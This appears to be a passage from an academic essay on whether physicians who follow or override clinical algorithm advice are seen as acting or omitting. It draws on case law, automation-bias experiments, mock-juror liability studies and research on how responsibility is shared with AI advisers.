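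When an algorithm recommends not treating a patient, approval and veto systems usually have the same result, because the patient stays untreated either way. They differ when the patient is already receiving treatment and the algorithm recommends stopping it. Under an approval system the treatment continues until someone agrees to stop it, and under a veto system it stops unless someone objects. A physician who approves the withdrawal does something, but what she does is end an intervention. English law has dealt with a case of this kind, though no algorithm was involved.

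### Whose process is running

Anthony Bland was 17 when the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium cut off the oxygen to his brain. It left him in a persistent vegetative state, breathing unaided and fed through a tube. His doctors saw no prospect of recovery, and the hospital asked the courts whether it could lawfully stop feeding him. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it could. The judges considered withdrawing the treatment an omission. Doctors had no duty to continue treatment that no longer served his interests, so stopping it was not a crime, whereas a lethal injection would have been murder.

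Lord Goff, one of the judges, considered the objection that switching off a life-support machine looks like an act. He compared the doctor with an intruder who switches off the machine out of malice. He reasoned that the doctor is only ceasing to provide treatment and is in the same position as a doctor who never started it, whereas the intruder interferes with treatment that somebody else is providing.

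A doctor and an intruder who each switch off a patient's life support may make exactly the same movement, and in both cases the patient would have lived longer if that person had been absent. Both are acting under the movement, absence and ignorance tests, and under Bennett's definition. Lord Goff's distinction depends instead on whether the person stopped their own process or someone else's.

Unlike a disease, the procedure booked for noon is the hospital's own treatment of its patient. If the physician cancels it, she resembles a doctor who withdraws treatment, which on Lord Goff's reasoning is an omission. If she lets it go ahead, her own team operates on her patient, and it would be odd for her to describe this as letting nature take its course. Her excuse under the veto system is therefore weaker than the table suggests, at least if she is in charge of the patient's care. A visiting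 consultant who notices the booking on a colleague's screen and says nothing could more plausibly claim to have merely stood by.

A court's classification is not evidence of how people in general see such cases, and the judges in *Bland* were deciding specifically whether the doctors would commit murder. Lord Mustill, one of the judges, agreed with the result but saw no relevant ethical difference between letting Bland die and ending his life. Ordinary reactions may also conflict with the court's classification. Baron and Ritov note that many people will not end life-sustaining treatment even if they would not have started it in an otherwise identical case. If withdrawal felt like an omission to them, they should find stopping about as easy as not starting.

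Changing the workflow could remove the difficulty of classifying the doctor's conduct, which is a reason to doubt that the classification carries much moral weight. If a ventilator stopped after 24 hours unless a doctor renewed it, letting it lapse would clearly be an omission, but the patient would die just as he would if someone switched it off. Ritov and Baron mention laws that expire unless legislators renew them, but object that this can go too far against the status quo. They suggest requiring a decision either way. Software can easily do this by not proceeding until the physician chooses whether to treat.

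### A ventilator on its preset settings

In hospital software, a doctor often approves an order that contains preset values, which stand unless the doctor changes them. Richardson discusses a fictional case, written by the editors of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, in which Dr R, a trainee in intensive care, puts a 60-year-old woman with lung disease on a ventilator. The ordering system supplies preset pressure settings, which his colleagues and supervisors have used for earlier patients. The pressure probably injures her lungs, and she dies eight hours after admission. Dr R tells the hospital's safety committee that he has only now realized the presets were wrong for her.

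The committee suspects that Dr R "selected" settings that were too high, while Richardson writes that he "did not modify" them. Both descriptions are accurate. Nothing would have happened to the patient without Dr R's order, so ordering the ventilator was an action. But once he had ordered it, the system's pressure setting would take effect unless he changed it, so he was in a veto system with respect to the pressure that probably killed her.

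People probably choose between the two descriptions based on where they think the mistake lay. The decision to ventilate seems to have been correct, and the mistake was in the pressure, which he left unchanged. A lawyer for the family could reply that he ordered a ventilator at a particular pressure, since nobody orders one without a pressure. The same problem arises when an algorithm recommends a procedure and also fills in the dose of the anaesthetic. With a single click, the physician approves the procedure and merely fails to correct the dose.

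Richardson says that defaults exploit "our strong desire to do nothing", and that Dr R would have had to think about the settings if the form had been blank. The presets had probably also prevented simple typing errors by other doctors, so removing the presets might harm more patients than it saved. She would judge him against trainees at the same level using the same system, and not discipline him if any of them could have made the same mistake. His seniors should have checked the settings, and the hospital should have supplied instructions and tested the presets before using them in intensive care.

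She also gives the opposing argument, which she attributes to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the use of defaults to steer choices. On this view, Dr R should take full responsibility because he was free to change the numbers. But that freedom was rather limited, since he didn't know that he needed to change anything. Ignorance was one of the features that made people more lenient in the stories, but there the person didn't know that he could affect the outcome. Dr R knew he could set the pressure but didn't know he should, and people may be less lenient about that in a trained doctor.

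### When the algorithm is silent

An algorithm that warns of danger also influences people when it gives no warning. Automation researchers call it a commission error when people carry out a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. These terms describe the person's relation to the software, so they can give the opposite answer to the ordinary meanings of act and omission, as an experiment on prescribing shows.

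Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. For each patient, the list of requested medicines contained one genuine error, such as a dangerous dose or combination. The researchers judged most of these errors to be serious and one potentially lethal. In some scenarios the software warned about the genuine error. In others it missed the error and issued a false warning about a safe medicine. In the rest it checked nothing, and the students knew this. They could look up any drug in a reference built into the system, and the researchers told them always to do so because the warnings were occasionally wrong. These are the shares of scenarios in which students went wrong:

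| Mistake | No checking | Correct warnings | Incorrect warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the genuine error ("omission error") | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine ("commission error") | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Good warnings helped a great deal, but bad warnings raised the rates of missed errors by 28.7 percentage points and withheld medicines by 56.9 points compared with no checking. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) likewise reports that most research finds better overall performance with such systems, though people often overlook the new errors the systems introduce.

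The labels "omission error" and "commission error" are reversed here if we use the words in their moral sense. A student who made an "omission error" prescribed something dangerous, which is an action. A student who made a "commission error" failed to give a patient a medicine he needed, which is an omission. If a patient died in each case, we would expect people to blame the student who made the "omission error" more, because people usually blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. So a finding that automation causes commission errors does not show that it makes people act.

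The false warnings also bear on approval and veto, because students couldn't respond to them by doing nothing. They had to either remove the medicine or override the warning and give a reason. Students still withheld the safe medicine in almost two-thirds of these scenarios, which inertia can't fully explain. They may have believed the warning because they had heard that the system was highly accurate, or they may have preferred not to write a reason. So requiring people to make a choice evidently doesn't make them check whether the warning is right.

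The figure for missed errors is harder to interpret, because the missing warning always came with a false one. Each scenario contained one genuine error, and a student who saw a warning about another medicine may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. The 28.7 points could therefore partly reflect the false warning, not just the missing one. A version in which the software missed the error and gave no other warning would separate the two effects. The participants were also students, who missed about half the errors even without software, and no real patients were at risk.

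*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed earlier studies and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, so they might rely more on silence when they are busy. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and gave them longer lists of medicines in others, but neither reliably changed how much bad warnings misled them. The researchers suspect that the screen made it easy to resume after an interruption and that the easy and difficult lists were too similar.

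In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses cases. They distinguish it from omission bias because a physician who trusts the system in this way may have no preference for inaction; she believes there is nothing to act on. They stress that it is a concept nobody has yet validated.

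When software flags nothing, that is often good evidence that nothing is wrong, but it is hard to say when trusting it becomes a mistake. Suppose software detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a nodule, the software clears 883 people, one of whom has a nodule. A radiologist has a reason to look less hard at those 883 images, since the risk has fallen from 2% to about 0.1%. But if the software detects only half the nodules in a similar group of 1,000 patients, 10 of the 892 it clears have one. Their risk is about ten times higher, and the radiologist sees no difference on the screen.

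When an algorithm raises no alert, whether the human acts or omits depends on what is already under way. A radiologist who trusts an all-clear leaves the patient untreated, which is an omission on every view, because no treatment is both the natural course and what the algorithm advised. A prescriber who gets no warning and completes a prescription is acting, and the lack of a warning was in effect advice to go ahead.

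Karraz and Shahin argue that harm from a system's silence is hard to trace, because the record shows a clinician who missed a diagnosis and nothing from the software. That seems right when the system displays nothing. It is less convincing for a "no findings" result or a low-risk score, which their definition of silence also covers, because a hospital can log those like any other output.

Karraz and Shahin also claim that the usual remedy doesn't work. Some systems require a clinician to record her own judgement before she sees the software's output, but they say that when the software is silent, there is no moment at which to do this. In their X-ray example, the department imposes the requirement only on images that the software has flagged, so the radiologist could infer from the request for an independent reading that the software had found something. To keep readings independent, a department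 would have to require one for every image, including those the software clears, and the radiologist would no longer save any time on the cleared images.

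## Responsibility felt and blame assigned after following or overriding

A radiologist accepts the software's finding that a scan is clear and fails to report a patient's brain bleed. She may feel responsible and a jury may blame her, but the two judgements can differ, as regret and criticism did in the hitch-hiker story. If following an algorithm is an omission, both felt responsibility and blame should be milder when a physician has followed bad advice. Researchers have measured blame far more often than felt responsibility.

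### Jurors and the missed bleed

Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI. Half did when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when AI had found it.

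A flag from the software is advice to report a bleed, which is an action. A radiologist who reports nothing after a flag overrides that advice by refraining. If the software finds nothing, a radiologist who reports nothing is following advice to refrain. Jurors' verdicts differed by more than 20 points between these two versions, although the radiologist's conduct and the patient's injury were the same. This suggests that jurors considered more than whether she had acted.

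The omission view and the conformity view both predict this gap. They make different predictions about a radiologist who wrongly reports a bleed because the software flagged one, and whose patient is then harmed by the treatment, but the study did not include such a case.

Jurors may also have treated the flag as evidence, reasoning that a careful radiologist should have seen a bleed that software could detect, whereas a bleed that both missed may have been faint. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports more results from the same study of 1,334 adults. In a second case, involving a missed lung cancer, 79% found the radiologist liable when the software had flagged the cancer and 64% when it hadn't. Telling jurors that half of the software's alarms were false reduced the share who found the radiologist liable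 for missing the flagged bleed from 73% to 49%, about the same as for a bleed that the software had missed. This fits the idea that jurors used the flag to judge how visible the bleed was, but it also fits the conformity view, since unreliable advice creates a weaker expectation that anyone will follow it.

Following the all-clear did little to help the radiologist. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, since the margin of error for that comparison is about 8 points either way if the participants were divided evenly into five groups.

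In a follow-up study that came out in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researchers varied how the radiologist worked with the software. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when he or she read the scan once, compared with 53% when the scan was read twice. The software had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it in both versions, so a difference between acting and refraining can't explain the 22-point gap. Jurors were probably giving credit for care, which also reduced anticipated regret in Reb and Connolly's studies.

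AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that doctors had ordered the scan while checking for a stroke. After the radiologist missed the bleed, the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. The radiologist refrained from reporting a bleed, but the patient would probably not have received the drug if no radiologist had cleared the scan. Clearing the scan was therefore an action when judged by what would have happened in the radiologist's absence, the best-supported feature in the experiments by Spranca and colleagues. So even the version in which the radiologist overrides the software isn't purely a case of refraining.

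### A standard or a nonstandard dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a case in which the physician always treats the patient. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

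Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave the same case to new samples in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, and they asked the physicians to judge as experts. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received. Overriding advice to give the nonstandard dose meant giving the standard one, and vice versa.

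| Sample | Standard dose, followed | Standard dose, overrode | Nonstandard dose, followed | Nonstandard dose, overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

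The physician who followed the algorithm got the better rating in all eight comparisons, although some of the German differences are too small to rely on. In the two US samples, the effects of the advice and the dose add up exactly. Overriding lowered the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the patient received. The nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 and 0.29, whether or not the algorithm had recommended it. The conformity view predicts something like this if the algorithm and the profession each set a norm. Feldman and colleagues found that the effects of different kinds of norm on regret added up in a similar way.

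The sums also explain why a physician gains no protection by rejecting nonstandard advice, a finding both papers emphasise. In the 2023 US sample, a physician who rejected it gained 0.29 for giving the standard dose but lost 0.42 for overriding, ending up slightly worse off.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept advice would strengthen as medical AI became more common. In the American samples, the penalty for overriding instead shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues still call their result a replication, which is fair because the pattern is the same. The two surveys seem to have worded the question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes.

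Every physician in these stories gives the patient a drug, so the experiments measure the penalty for going against advice but can't show whether advice changes how people see an action. They also can't rule out that people blame the follower less because she shares responsibility with the algorithm. And since the nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg is five times the standard 900 mg, the penalty for choosing it may partly reflect a dislike of aggressive treatment.

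The 2020 study lost many participants, including 693 who failed comprehension checks. That left 761 people who had read about a physician accepting the advice and 595 who had read about one rejecting it. If the groups started out equal, the rejection stories were harder to understand. Some readers may have assumed that the physician would go along with the system, which would be a small sign that they saw following it as normal, but the rejection stories may simply have been more confusing. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when they include everyone.

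### Sharing the blame with an adviser

People might blame a follower less because the follower and the algorithm both contributed to the decision, and each therefore bears only part of the responsibility. Albright's Kentucky judges could similarly assign some of the responsibility to the legislature. This explanation involves neither baselines nor norms.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how far advice excuses people when real money is at stake. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Some first read advice urging one option or the other, written by another participant or by the language model GPT-4. Another 633 people served as evaluators. For each combination of advice and choice, each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their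 own points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent.

On average, evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the advice had recommended the selfish option and 6.12 if it had recommended the generous one. Punishment did not differ reliably between advice written by a person and advice written by GPT-4.

Comparison with the group that received no advice helps separate the explanations. If people only divide responsibility between those who contributed, a decision-maker who rejects advice should bear as much blame as one who never received any. Sharing can therefore explain why evaluators were more lenient toward those who followed selfish advice, but not why they were harsher toward those who overrode generous advice. The missed bleed is stronger evidence of this, because blame rose by about 17 points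 when the radiologist disagreed with the software and fell by only about 6 when she agreed.

Another result is even harder to explain by shared responsibility. Evaluators spent more points punishing people who gave to charity against selfish advice than people who gave without advice (2.24 versus 1.92 when a person had written the advice). Rejecting bad advice and doing the better thing ought to count in their favour. The difference is small, but it suggests that some evaluators dislike people going against advice regardless of its content.

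Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale where 0 meant that the decision-maker was fully responsible and 100 meant that the adviser was. For a selfish choice that followed advice, they put the figure at about 38 for a human adviser and 36 for GPT-4. When the decision-maker had gone against a human adviser, they put it at about 16. So they thought that someone who follows advice shares responsibility with the adviser, and that software can take nearly as large a share as a person. But the scale partly forced this result, because evaluators could give the adviser more responsibility only by giving the decision-maker less.

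Neither payment in this experiment counts as doing nothing, so the experiment, like the chemotherapy studies, can show the effect of going against advice but not how advice affects omissions.

### What the decision-maker feels

Some of the earliest experiments on sharing responsibility with a machine used a variant of the dictator game, in which a player divides money and the recipient has no say. In the variant, two people or a person and a computer made the decision together. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported that the type of partner strongly affected perceived responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect on responsibility or guilt in a later working paper with the same title (2018), and also reported no effect on perceived responsibility in the published article (2019). They did find that people chose selfishly more often with a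 computer than alone, but people behaved much the same with a human partner. Sharing a decision may therefore change what people do, but these experiments give no stable evidence that sharing it with a machine feels different from sharing it with a person.

The computer in that game was a partner, not an adviser. Leib and colleagues cite their earlier work on advice, in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether the advice came from a human or an AI. They also cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms. Some people may still use software to share responsibility. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let players with $10 to divide bring ChatGPT into the decision if they spent some extra time, and those who saw the AI as more responsible were more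 likely to do so. This complicates studies of felt responsibility in real workplaces, because the people who use an algorithm most may be those who most want to share responsibility.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in all, on a two-member bank team whose loan processing had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member had caused the harm. Participants held a human team member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

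One of the studies also compared how responsible people felt with how responsible they held someone else. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who imagined being the employee gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. People who judged another employee gave 64 and 55. Self-ratings were about 9 points lower, but the AI raised both ratings by a similar amount. Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI has this effect because people see it as having little freedom to do otherwise. They didn't preregister the studies, and the employee in the story neither follows nor overrides a recommendation.

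In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The version published in 2025 reports that they felt less responsible while interacting with either of two AIs. This is compatible with the previous finding if people feel less responsible with an AI than when deciding alone, but more responsible than with a human colleague.

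However, the cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling an event through one's own actions. Researchers can ask people about it directly or measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. The indirect measure is meant to capture the feeling before people reflect on it.

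A physician's feeling of agency can also differ from her considered judgement about what she did. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people who instructed a computer to act experienced agency over its first action but had no unreflective feeling of agency over the final outcome. A physician who signs an order also starts something that others finish. She might feel that she booked the procedure but not that she injured the patient, and still conclude later that the injury was her doing.

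In that experiment, the person gives the instruction and the computer obeys, which is the reverse of a person following an algorithm's recommendation. The measure may also work differently with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding reflects the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in pairs of a person and a computer. So weak binding with software wouldn't prove that the user feels little agency.

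### When there is only one option to follow

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that following an algorithm can lower felt responsibility for an action. Its 274 online participants supervised an autonomous delivery drone during ten short flights. When the drone ran into trouble, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. On the last flight every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated how responsible they felt.

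People with a single option felt clearly less responsible than the rest. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. At least in this task, felt responsibility depended on having any choice at all.

Participants with one option followed advice to act when they selected the manoeuvre the AI offered. They could have overridden the AI by rejecting everything, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that overrides were rare because doing nothing could not solve the drone's problem. The physician in the infection case has a real alternative, which is to leave the patient untreated at a similar risk. She therefore resembles the participants with two options, who felt no relief. A physician whose hospital always expects her signature might feel more like the participants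 with one option.

The study also offers little support for the idea that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility. When participants felt less responsible, they didn't hold the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change either, although one of their tests shows some difference. The total may therefore have fallen, which is a worry if a company employs an overseer so that somebody is responsible.

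### What clinicians say about themselves

None of the experiments found so far measures how responsible clinicians feel after following or overriding an algorithm, but interviews give some idea. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice regarded responsibility as inseparable from being a physician, whether or not AI was involved. Yet some of them acknowledged that AI recommendations could subtly influence their own sense of responsibility. In *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most participants likewise thought that responsibility stays with doctors and their team, but one concern was that doctors might come to feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI.

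A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who "sits back" and trusts the machine, and whose patient then commits suicide. The speaker called this "still the psychiatrist's fault". "Sits back" describes following as passive, as the omission view does, but the speaker does not excuse the colleague for it. So even if people see following as an omission, that may not reduce the blame on a professional who has a duty to check.

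Other physicians in the same interviews worried about legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. These physicians therefore feared blame whether they followed the AI or overrode it. Interviews can't show which fear is stronger, or whether either would affect how a physician felt after a patient was harmed.

### The missing comparison

A decisive experiment must include a physician who follows advice to act and one who overrides that advice by refraining. To distinguish reclassification from conformity, it must also include one who follows advice to refrain. The table shows how close each experiment comes to this design.

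| Experiment | What the decision-maker does | Advice to act, overridden by refraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed brain bleed | Stays silent, with or against the software | Yes, but nobody follows advice to act |
| Chemotherapy dose | Gives a drug in every version | No |
| Money for self or charity | Chooses one of two payments | No |
| Drone with one safe option | Selects the option or rejects it | Yes, but rarely, and without a separate rating |
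| Cadets and drone attacks | Attacks or holds fire | Possibly, but the reported results are averages |
| Bank team and shared dictator game | Decides with a partner | No |

No experiment found so far makes the comparison that would show whether advice to operate turns the operation into an omission or leaves it an action that people expect. The missed bleed and chemotherapy studies are evidence that *d*, the burden of going against advice, is above zero, but they don't estimate *a*, the burden of having acted, when the advice is to act. All of these results would look the same whether the operation counted as an omission or an expected action.

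The cadets' task may be the easiest to adapt, because it already contains a choice between acting and not acting. Researchers would need to report responsibility separately for cadets who attacked on advice, held fire on advice, and did either against advice. To test whether responsibility is shared with the AI, they would also need a group of cadets without an AI and separate scales for the operator's responsibility and the AI's, so that a lower rating for one would not force a higher rating for the other.

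Such a study would still share a problem with the blame experiments above. When a patient is harmed, the algorithm appears to have been wrong if the physician followed it and right if she overrode it. Tobia and colleagues describe the advice as wrong in the stories where the physician accepts it and correct in those where she rejects it. Part of the penalty for overriding may therefore be a penalty for ignoring good advice. Telling jurors that the patient would have suffered the same injury either way would remove this difference, but it would also make the case less like a real lawsuit.

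### From vignettes to the ward

The mock jurors in the chemotherapy studies each rated a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Many malpractice claims also settle before a jury sees them. Tacconelli and colleagues reused the original cancer story, so their results show that the pattern holds across time and in two countries, but not whether it holds for other illnesses. Their physicians came from four academic hospitals and rated someone else's decision. Physicians may forgive a colleague more or less easily than they forgive themselves.

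In these stories, a patient has already been harmed. A physician deciding whether to sign doesn't know what will happen, and usually nothing goes wrong. She has to weigh how likely harm is and how people would judge her afterwards. Tobia and colleagues note that if she is confident the advice will hurt her patient, the expected harm should outweigh the legal protection she would get from accepting it.

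A working clinician also chooses whether to override, whereas an experimenter assigns the override at random. Random assignment makes the experiments informative about blame, but it removes the reasons a physician usually has for overriding. If having a good reason protects people from regret, as Connolly and Zeelenberg proposed, the experiments may overstate how bad an overriding physician would feel. Hospital records wouldn't settle this either, because physicians probably override most often when they are most confident.

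Jurors' reactions can still matter to people who never go to court. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) argues that liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice, whether hospitals adopt the tools and what developers build. But physicians respond to the blame they expect, and the interviews suggest that some expect it whether they follow the advice or override it.

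Actual penalties are a poor guide to how blame for following an algorithm compares with blame for overriding it. Leib and colleagues mention courts fining lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. Those cases came to light because the lawyers had put false information into court documents. If a lawyer ignored good advice from the same software and lost the case, the record would probably not show it.

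## When following stops feeling like inaction

On the omission view, a physician who follows advice to operate has let events take their course, because the advice has become the baseline. This can be right only if she, or whoever judges her, takes the recommended course for granted, and there are at least six situations in which they may not. The evidence for these is uneven, and much of it comes from experiments that didn't involve advice from software.

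| Situation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The advice conflicts with standard practice, a colleague or a second algorithm | Argument, with some support from mock jurors |
| The physician reached a judgement before seeing the advice | Data on how far doctors changed their estimates |
| Everyone overrides the software | Argument |
| The treatment itself does the harm | Data on vaccines, without an adviser |
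| The physician has a specific reason to think the advice wrong | Argument, with weak data on confidence |
| Her role carries a duty to act | Data on other roles, without an algorithm |

None of these studies asked whether following advice felt like doing nothing, so even the data support the conditions only indirectly.

### A rival for the baseline

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes an imaginary 75-year-old patient who comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

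Several courses of action could count as the baseline here. Doctors usually treat clots in the lung with blood thinners, which favours the algorithm's advice. But clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. Dr Parker's plan is another possible baseline, and leaving the clot untreated is the most obvious one. If Dr Parker follows the algorithm and the patient bleeds, it would be strange to say that the doctor merely allowed the bleeding to happen.

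The difficulty is clearer when two algorithms disagree. Suppose one system advises the physician to operate on the infected patient and another advises her to leave the infection alone. Whichever she follows, she overrides the other. In the earlier scheme, *a* was the extra burden of having acted and *d* the extra burden of having gone against advice. Operating now carries *a* + *d* and not operating carries *d*. If both systems count equally, the difference between the two options is *a*, just as it would be if nobody had advised her. If her hospital relies on one system and barely looks at the other, overriding the first carries a larger *d*, so its advice still affects the comparison.

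Mock jurors in the chemotherapy studies likewise treated standard practice as a second norm alongside the advice, not as a replacement for it.

As a remedy, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose asking another physician whenever the AI and the physician in charge disagree, so that neither view wins automatically. But the rule applies only to disagreements, so a physician can avoid the extra consultation by giving way before anyone notices the disagreement. Like the form in the threshold model, the consultation adds a fixed amount of work to overriding and so pushes her towards following. It is less likely to make following feel passive, because a physician who abandons her plan to avoid a phone call knows that she has abandoned it.

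Pozzi and colleagues object that disagreements don't always need resolving in favour of one side, because the physician and the software may both be wrong or both be partly right. In their case, the doctor could take a middle option, a short course of blood thinners with a lower risk of bleeding. A doctor who chose it would have followed the advice to treat but overridden the advice on dose, so neither "following" nor "overriding" describes the decision well.

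Defenders of the omission view can answer all this by saying that only advice people rely on sets the baseline. Where a guideline carries more weight than the algorithm, the guideline sets the baseline, and following the algorithm against it is an action. This is consistent, but it means the physician can't tell whether she is acting or omitting until she knows which source other people take more seriously, and her colleagues and a jury may disagree about that.

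### A judgement made before the advice

If a physician has decided to leave an infection untreated and then reads advice to operate, following that advice means abandoning her own plan. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, studied what doctors do in a similar position. They gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) 20 descriptions each of imaginary patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated how many out of 100 similar people would have the disease, then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator built into some British GP software, and could revise the first answer.

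The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the algorithm's, as a share of the gap between the two. A GP who first says 20%, sees the algorithm's 10% and settles on 14% has moved 6 of the 10 points, a weight of 0.6. The average was 0.54, so the GPs gave the algorithm's estimates about as much weight as their own. Earlier studies, mostly with students and less serious questions, usually found much lower weights.

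GPs kept their first estimate in 29.0% of responses, adopted the algorithm's figure exactly in 27.2%, and ended up near the midpoint between the two in only 12%. About 38% of final answers were at least four-fifths of the way from the first estimate to the algorithm's figure, whereas most should have been close to that figure if the advice had become the baseline.

The design also removed one kind of inaction. GPs who wanted to keep their first estimate had to retype it, so that no one would keep it out of laziness. In software that keeps the first entry unless the doctor edits it, staying with her own judgement would be the omission, and more than 29% of answers might stay the same.

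Pálfi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experienced GPs claimed to ignore an algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement. The 157 GPs in their own study generally didn't do this. The further their judgement was from the algorithm's recommendation, the further they moved towards it, and the movement tailed off only slightly at large distances. Half had first read how the algorithm was built and how accurate it was, but this made no reliable difference. People's accounts of how they treat conflicting advice may be a poor guide to what they do.

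The study is less informative about responsibility, because QCancer gives a probability rather than a recommendation. A GP who raises her estimate from 2% to 10% still has to decide whether to refer the patient, and she may well feel that the referral was her decision. But the study shows that GPs often keep their earlier judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that advice sets the baseline whenever it appears.

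Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that good algorithms make such clashes unavoidable. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, a physician gets 80 right and an algorithm gets 90 right. They must disagree on at least 10, and the algorithm can improve on her answers only where they disagree. Marwaha and colleagues say that physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. The GPs' average weight of 0.54 makes this look slightly too pessimistic, but they tended to take all of the advice or none of it, which suggests that many had no settled way of combining it with their own judgment.

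The omission view therefore fits best when the physician has no opinion of her own yet. If she already has a plan and the advice matches it, following the advice changes nothing, and she can hardly say that the advice rather than her own judgement set the baseline. Following the advice can do the most good when it conflicts with her plan, but that is also when it feels most like changing course.

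Defenders of the view can say that this is often the case, because software can show its advice before a doctor has thought about the patient, and people follow advice more closely when they see it first. They can also say that her first judgement is private, so a jury that sees only the recommendation, the signature and the injury may treat the recommendation as the baseline even if she never did. She would then feel responsible for something that others excuse. But some systems require clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the software's advice. That record would show the jury that she changed her mind, so a safeguard meant to make her think for herself would also make following look more like an action.

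### Alerts that everyone clicks past

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software gives so many unimportant warnings that its doctors click past nearly every alert. Overriding is then normal. On norm theory, a doctor who overrides an alert there is like Mr. Smith, who often picked up hitch-hikers, and she would regret a bad outcome less than a doctor who overrides once a year. A doctor who obeys the alert, cancels the order and looks for another drug is doing something unusual.

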